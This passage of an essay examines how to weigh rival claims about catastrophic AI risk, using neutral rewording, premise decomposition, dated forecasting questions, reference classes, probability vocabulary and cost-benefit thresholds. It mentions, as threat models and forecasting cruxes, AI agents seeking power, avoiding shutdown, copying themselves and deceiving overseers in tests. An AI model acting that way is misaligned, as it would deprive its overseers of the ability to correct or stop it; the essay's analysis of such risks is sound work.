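In neutral words, the warning is that there is some chance that, within some number of years, AI systems will be able to cause as much destruction as nuclear weapons. Andreessen's sentence becomes a prediction that AI will never cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster and has some chance of bringing enormous benefits.

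Both sentences could be true, even though they sound like opposite sides of an argument. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without destroying the world, so AI could rival them and not destroy it either. Andreessen also makes the bolder claim, because he says "will not" where the other sentence says only "may."

It is hard to change the tone of a claim without changing the claim itself. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a language model rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and showed them to conservatives. In their first experiment, the model could only swap emotive words for milder ones, so an "attack" on a civil rights law became "criticism" of it. Among 176 Republicans, the milder headlines raised trust by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, indistinguishable from no effect. A separate group of conservatives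 compared the two versions and thought a factual claim had changed in 24% of their judgments.

In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete and were more willing to consider the writer's view, and liberals did not react against the changes. But the researchers had asked the model to match a conservative style of communication, so it was tailoring the headlines to conservatives as much as neutralizing them. One of the examples they gave the model turned "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" into a headline about growing concerns over unlawful actions, which replaces a claim about danger with a claim about what people are worried about. Restating the nuclear warning as "Concerns are growing about the power of AI" would be the same mistake, because checking whether that sentence is true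 would not show whether AI is dangerous.

Neither experiment measured whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. No 2025 or 2026 trial seems to have tested this for neutral rewrites of claims about AI risk. The best indirect support for such rewrites is Chen and colleagues' finding that readers were worse at naming fallacies in emotional versions of an argument.

People who use a language model for this step should check its work. Feroz and Kunst also had six models play the part of the human participants, and all six predicted that swapping words would work. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from four separately developed families gave Chinese news headlines different ratings for how misleading and how severe they were, depending on the framing. A model asked to rate an alarming claim may therefore react to its alarming wording, so it is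 safer to have the model write a neutral version and a person compare that version with the original.

### Splitting it into premises

Koçak and colleagues sort the premises in arguments about AI into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The nuclear warning contains all four kinds. Its definitional premise concerns what counts as rivaling a nuclear weapon, and its factual premise concerns what AI systems can do now. The causal premises are that capabilities will keep growing and that someone, or some system, could use them to cause mass destruction despite people's defenses. The next sentence in the packet calls for immediate measures, which adds a moral premise about how much safety is worth.

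A fuller argument is easier to split. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, one of the three sources for the packet, also compare AI's destructive potential to that of nuclear weapons. They reduce the case for worrying about power-seeking AI to three premises, which they call plausible but not certain:

- People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
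- Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still be attractive to use.
- Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

They conclude that such systems *could* disempower humanity. To conclude that they *would*, one needs a further premise, that people will fail to stop them. Suppose a reader gives the three premises 90%, 70% and 20%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and gives 30% to people failing to stop the systems. The result is

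$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \approx 3.8\%$$

Without the missing premise, the estimate would have been 12.6%. But this is only one route to catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe others, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. If the reader thinks the other routes independently carry a 2% risk, the total is about 5.7%.

Andreessen's case rests on the premises that AI is mathematics and code, that people build, own and control it, and that it has no motives because it is not alive. The premise about control assumes what his opponents dispute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raises an objection to the premise about motives, using an example that Hendrycks and colleagues repeat. A machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown would help it complete its task, whether or not it is alive or feels anything. Andreessen's case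 also depends on a prediction that others can examine, that existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with people who would use AI to kill.

Splitting a claim into parts can distort judgment as well as help it. In a 1994 experiment by psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Listing many routes to disaster may therefore make it seem more likely. A long chain of necessary conditions can make disaster seem less likely, because people tend to forget that one condition makes the next more probable. Studies have found that splitting a question into parts improves estimates of very uncertain quantities, but there seems to be no test of this method on long-range risks.

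### Writing questions that events can settle

Before a claim that uses terms such as "soon", "rival" and "immense power" can be tested, it needs a date, a threshold and someone to decide whether the threshold was reached. People might reasonably choose different dates and thresholds.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, will untrained people complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure at least twice as often with an AI model as with internet search alone? | A randomized trial published by a government AI institute |
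| By the end of 2028, will an AI system outside a test keep running for a week after its operators try to shut it down? | A report by the operators, confirmed by outside investigators |
| By the end of 2030, will a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI cut off electricity to ten million people for a week? | The affected government's published investigation |
| By the end of 2030, will a single event in which AI played a necessary part kill 100,000 people? | A finding by a United Nations body |

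For scale, a Russian cyberattack in 2015 left more than 200,000 people in Ukraine without power for several hours. A toll of 100,000 deaths is within the range of estimates for the bombing of Hiroshima.

The rules must void the question if nobody runs the laboratory trial by the end of 2028, because "no" would wrongly count as reassurance. The conditions also have to be about equally hard to meet. In one set of forecasting questions from the Forecasting Research Institute, one condition was an AI system that could break into secured computing clusters and run itself there. A reader pointed out that this would need skills that, among humans, would take a team of engineers. The other conditions seemed much easier to meet. Joining such conditions with "or" makes the hard one irrelevant, and joining them with "and" makes the easy ones irrelevant.

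A "no" to all four questions would be weak evidence against the nuclear warning, because the warning concerns what AI could do, and countries can have nuclear weapons for decades without using them. It would be even weaker support for Andreessen, whose prediction has no end date and so can be proved wrong but never right. People therefore have to judge his prediction by its premises, though the lack of an end date is no reason to reject it. Forecasters in tournaments have answered dated questions with some skill, but most of those questions concerned politics over a few months.

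### Choosing a comparison class

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) examines the comparison in the nuclear warning. Like nuclear technology, AI has both peaceful and military uses, and its failures could be catastrophic and irreversible. The main difference is that AI can spread faster. Fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, but anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its developers release it. The comparison therefore suggests how bad the worst outcomes could be but is little help in judging how likely they are. If anything, it overstates how easily governments could keep AI out of the wrong hands.

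For deliberate mass killing, a better reference class might be groups that have already tried it. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They wanted to bring about the end of the world and fell far short. A listener should ask what stopped such groups and whether AI would remove that obstacle. If they lacked technical skill, AI could make their past failures a poor guide to future attempts.

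Other reference classes are misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues list substances that people wrongly thought safe, including lead, asbestos and thalidomide. These examples are good reasons to avoid complacency, but a list of products that turned out to be harmful can't show how often new products cause harm. Mazur's collection, in which 18 of 31 warnings were valid, is less biased, but most of those hazards were far smaller than a nuclear war.

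Andreessen's sentence suggests comparing AI with other technologies that people feared would end the world. One was the first atomic bomb, which a Manhattan Project scientist had calculated might ignite the atmosphere. The team kept checking the figures until the day of the test. None of these fears has come true. Suppose there have been 20 such cases. Laplace's rule, a simple method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imagined catastrophe and one imagined escape to the record. That gives the next case a 1 in 22 chance of catastrophe, or about 4.5%. This crude estimate may be too high because it ignores what people know about each technology. But 20 cases without a catastrophe can't justify certainty that the next will be safe, especially when nobody would be left to record a failure.

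The choice of comparison class can decide the answer, so it is best to use several and report the range. Using comparison classes is the step with the strongest experimental support. Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some participants in a four-year forecasting tournament to receive training. The training took less than an hour and taught ten habits, starting with looking for a comparison class. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Forecasters who said they used comparison classes more often also did better, though Karvetski and colleagues consider such self-reports weak evidence.

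The trials tested the ten habits together, so the benefit of comparison classes alone is unknown. A 10% improvement is modest, such as lowering a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. Nobody has been able to test whether the training improves forecasts of events decades away.

### Asking what each side would expect to see

People can find reasons for almost any reading of the evidence after they have seen it, so it helps to write down beforehand what would count against their view. In the classic experiment on this, a 1984 follow-up to the 1979 death penalty study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students similar mixed evidence. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

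Telling students to be unbiased made no difference, but telling them to consider the opposite removed the gap in how the two sides rated the studies, and students no longer reported becoming more extreme. The students judged their own change of mind, a measure that Guess and Coppock later criticized. Still, the ratings suggest that resolving to ignore a speaker's tone will not achieve much, and that asking a specific question might. A reader alarmed by a test in which a model deceived its overseers could ask whether the same test would have reassured them if it had found no deception.

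Thinking of more alternatives does not always reduce bias. When another group of researchers asked people to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently, the task was so hard that people became more convinced the actual outcome had been inevitable. Thinking of two ways did not have that effect. These experiments also measured bias rather than accuracy, and someone with a well-founded view may become less accurate by giving weight to bad objections.

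*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, some concerned about AI and some skeptical. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. The two groups debated and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

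After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

| | Estimate now | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 20% | 40% | 26% | 16% |
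| Skeptic | 1% | 10% | 4% | 0.7% |

Each person's current estimate is the average of their two later ones, as it has to be. The gap between them is 19 points now. It would grow to 22 after a "yes", even though the skeptic's estimate would quadruple, and shrink to about 15 after a "no". The concerned person should therefore expect a gap of

$$0.4 \times 22 + 0.6 \times 15.3 \approx 18$$

which is one point smaller than today. Neither person is being stubborn. Both would learn something, but what they disagree about lies mostly beyond 2030.

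The exercise did show that part of the disagreement was about time. When asked about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the study's most surprising conclusions. Someone who heard only the skeptics' calm about this century might not guess that they thought a long-run disaster quite likely.

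Opponents who work together typically change their minds only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had tried such collaboration said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said they had learned when each side's theory applied, which would also be useful progress in a dispute about AI.

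### Considering the speaker

By this stage, tone can add less to the assessment. Hendrycks and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used imagery, stories and a simplified style because, unlike most of their work, this paper was for a wide audience. They might have written it that way however likely the risks were. Andreessen's cheerfulness is no more informative. His firm invests in technology companies, including AI companies, so he had reason to write a reassuring essay whether or not AI was safe.

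Screening off means that a reader who has worked through the premises learns little more from either writer's manner, except where a premise rests on something readers can't check. Studies have found that doctors' unease and forecasters' past accuracy are useful evidence, but researchers have not tested whether considering the speaker last leads to better judgments.

### Words for probabilities and confidence

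Policymakers rarely have time for all these steps and usually read someone else's summary, where "may" could mean almost anything. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office that produced intelligence estimates, ran into a similar problem in 1951, when his analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When an official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had understood them to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

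Some institutions have since given such words fixed meanings. The table compares the IPCC's scale with the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts.

| Phrase (IPCC / intelligence directive) | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
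| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Climate reports and intelligence briefings define words like "unlikely" differently. A 15% chance of losing control of AI would be "unlikely" in a climate report but "very unlikely" in an intelligence briefing.

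People misread terms like "very likely" even when they have the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Readers gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". Putting the numbers next to the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", reduced the error. A later study found the same pattern in many countries and languages.

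Both systems also separate probability from *confidence*, meaning how good the basis for the judgment is. The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The intelligence directive requires analysts to rate confidence as low, moderate or high, and forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 10% with low confidence, meaning that new evidence could easily change the figure.

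The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates harms with robust evidence from those that researchers know mainly from theory and laboratory work, which is close to a statement of confidence. The distinction shows a policymaker how well researchers have established a harm, but not how likely a future harm is. Someone who reads "limited evidence" as "low probability" will be reassured simply because researchers know little about the harm.

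### When an improbable claim is worth acting on

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't say what to do. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, which will otherwise occur with probability *p*. If the aim is to keep the expected loss as low as possible, the precaution is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A precaution that costs 1 and averts a loss of 50 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2%. At 5%, it saves 2.5 on average for a cost of 1. The disaster would still not happen 19 times in 20, and each time the people who paid for the precaution might look foolish. Similarly, an uneasy doctor who examines a child again might look foolish if the child is healthy, even if the second examination was a reasonable precaution.

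The threshold rises if the precaution is expensive or unreliable. It rises from 2% to 4% if the precaution works only half the time, and to 40% if the precaution costs 20 instead of 1. Forgone benefits count as costs too, so a long pause in AI development would need a much stronger case than a requirement to report accidents. The packet's call for "immediate, proactive measures" does not specify any, so a reader cannot tell whether the relevant threshold is 2% or 40%.

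Verbal scales are too coarse for this decision. The directive uses "almost no chance" for probabilities from 1% to 5%, a range that includes the 2% threshold, so a minister told that a catastrophe has "almost no chance" of happening could not tell whether to buy the precaution.

Policymakers also have to act while experts disagree. Suppose that one adviser puts the risk at 0.5% and another at 10%. A policymaker who thinks there is one chance in six that the worried adviser is right should use

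$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 10\% + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.5\% \approx 2.1\%$$

which is just enough to justify the precaution, although the policymaker thinks the calm adviser is probably right.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price gives the Space Shuttle as an example. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. A precaution that cost a thousandth of the loss it averted would have been worthwhile on the engineers' figure but not on the managers'.

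Price also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions set their thresholds according to which mistake is worse. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing one can be fatal, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who dismiss existential risks from AI carry a heavier burden of proof than those who raise them. That is right for precautions with little downside, such as funding research or testing models. It is less clear for precautions with large downsides, because *C* can be large too, and mistakenly holding back a lifesaving technology also kills people.

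Hendrycks and colleagues say that developing AI rapidly would be prudent only if the existential risk were negligible, and suggest a threshold of less than 0.001% per century. In the formula, this means treating the loss of humanity's future as at least 100,000 times as bad as the delay. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, many of whom might benefit from faster medical research, could accept all their premises about AI and still choose a higher threshold. That disagreement would be about values, so forecasting could not settle it.

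### Objections on behalf of emotion

Since values affect the threshold, removing emotion from a claim may remove something needed to make a decision. Anger at companies that impose a risk on everyone is partly about the lack of consent, which "The probability of catastrophe is 10%" leaves out.

An assessor can use a neutral restatement of the claim to estimate the probability of harm, *p*. What people fear losing, and who would be made to bear the risk, should instead inform the estimate of the loss, *L*, and judgments of fairness. A person's horror at extinction therefore counts toward *L* rather than *p*. Sometimes the moral complaint may be enough without any figures, as when a company exposes people to a danger it has hidden from them.

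Another objection is that demanding calm, which critics call *tone policing*, silences people who have been harmed. Someone who has lost a job or a child because of an AI system has more reason to be angry than the company's lawyer, so requiring calm favors the lawyer. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that victims suffer a kind of injustice when they must choose between anger that fits their situation and behavior that will help their cause.

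Restating a risk claim in neutral words lets a reader judge it without first requiring the speaker to calm down. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" six months before *Challenger* exploded. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled" by their recommendation. Both sides expressed emotion, but only the engineers had to prove that their concern was reasonable. Restated in neutral words, their argument was a specific, checkable claim that cold weather could make the seals fail.

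The listener, not the speaker, should restate a risk claim in neutral terms. An agency can accept a furious complaint and have its own staff write the neutral version, much as nurses in Melbourne began asking every parent the same question instead of waiting for the most insistent parents to speak up. The neutral version should include a victim's full account of what an AI system did to them, because that account is evidence.

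Whoever rewrites the claim still has power over its meaning. The examples from Feroz and Kunst show how easily an accusation can become a mere "concern", and an official with an interest in the outcome might prefer the weaker version. A simple safeguard is to show the restatement to the person who made the claim and ask whether it matches what they meant. People who scoff at AI risk should be given the same chance, since a scornful critic may also have a good argument that a calmer opponent has not answered.
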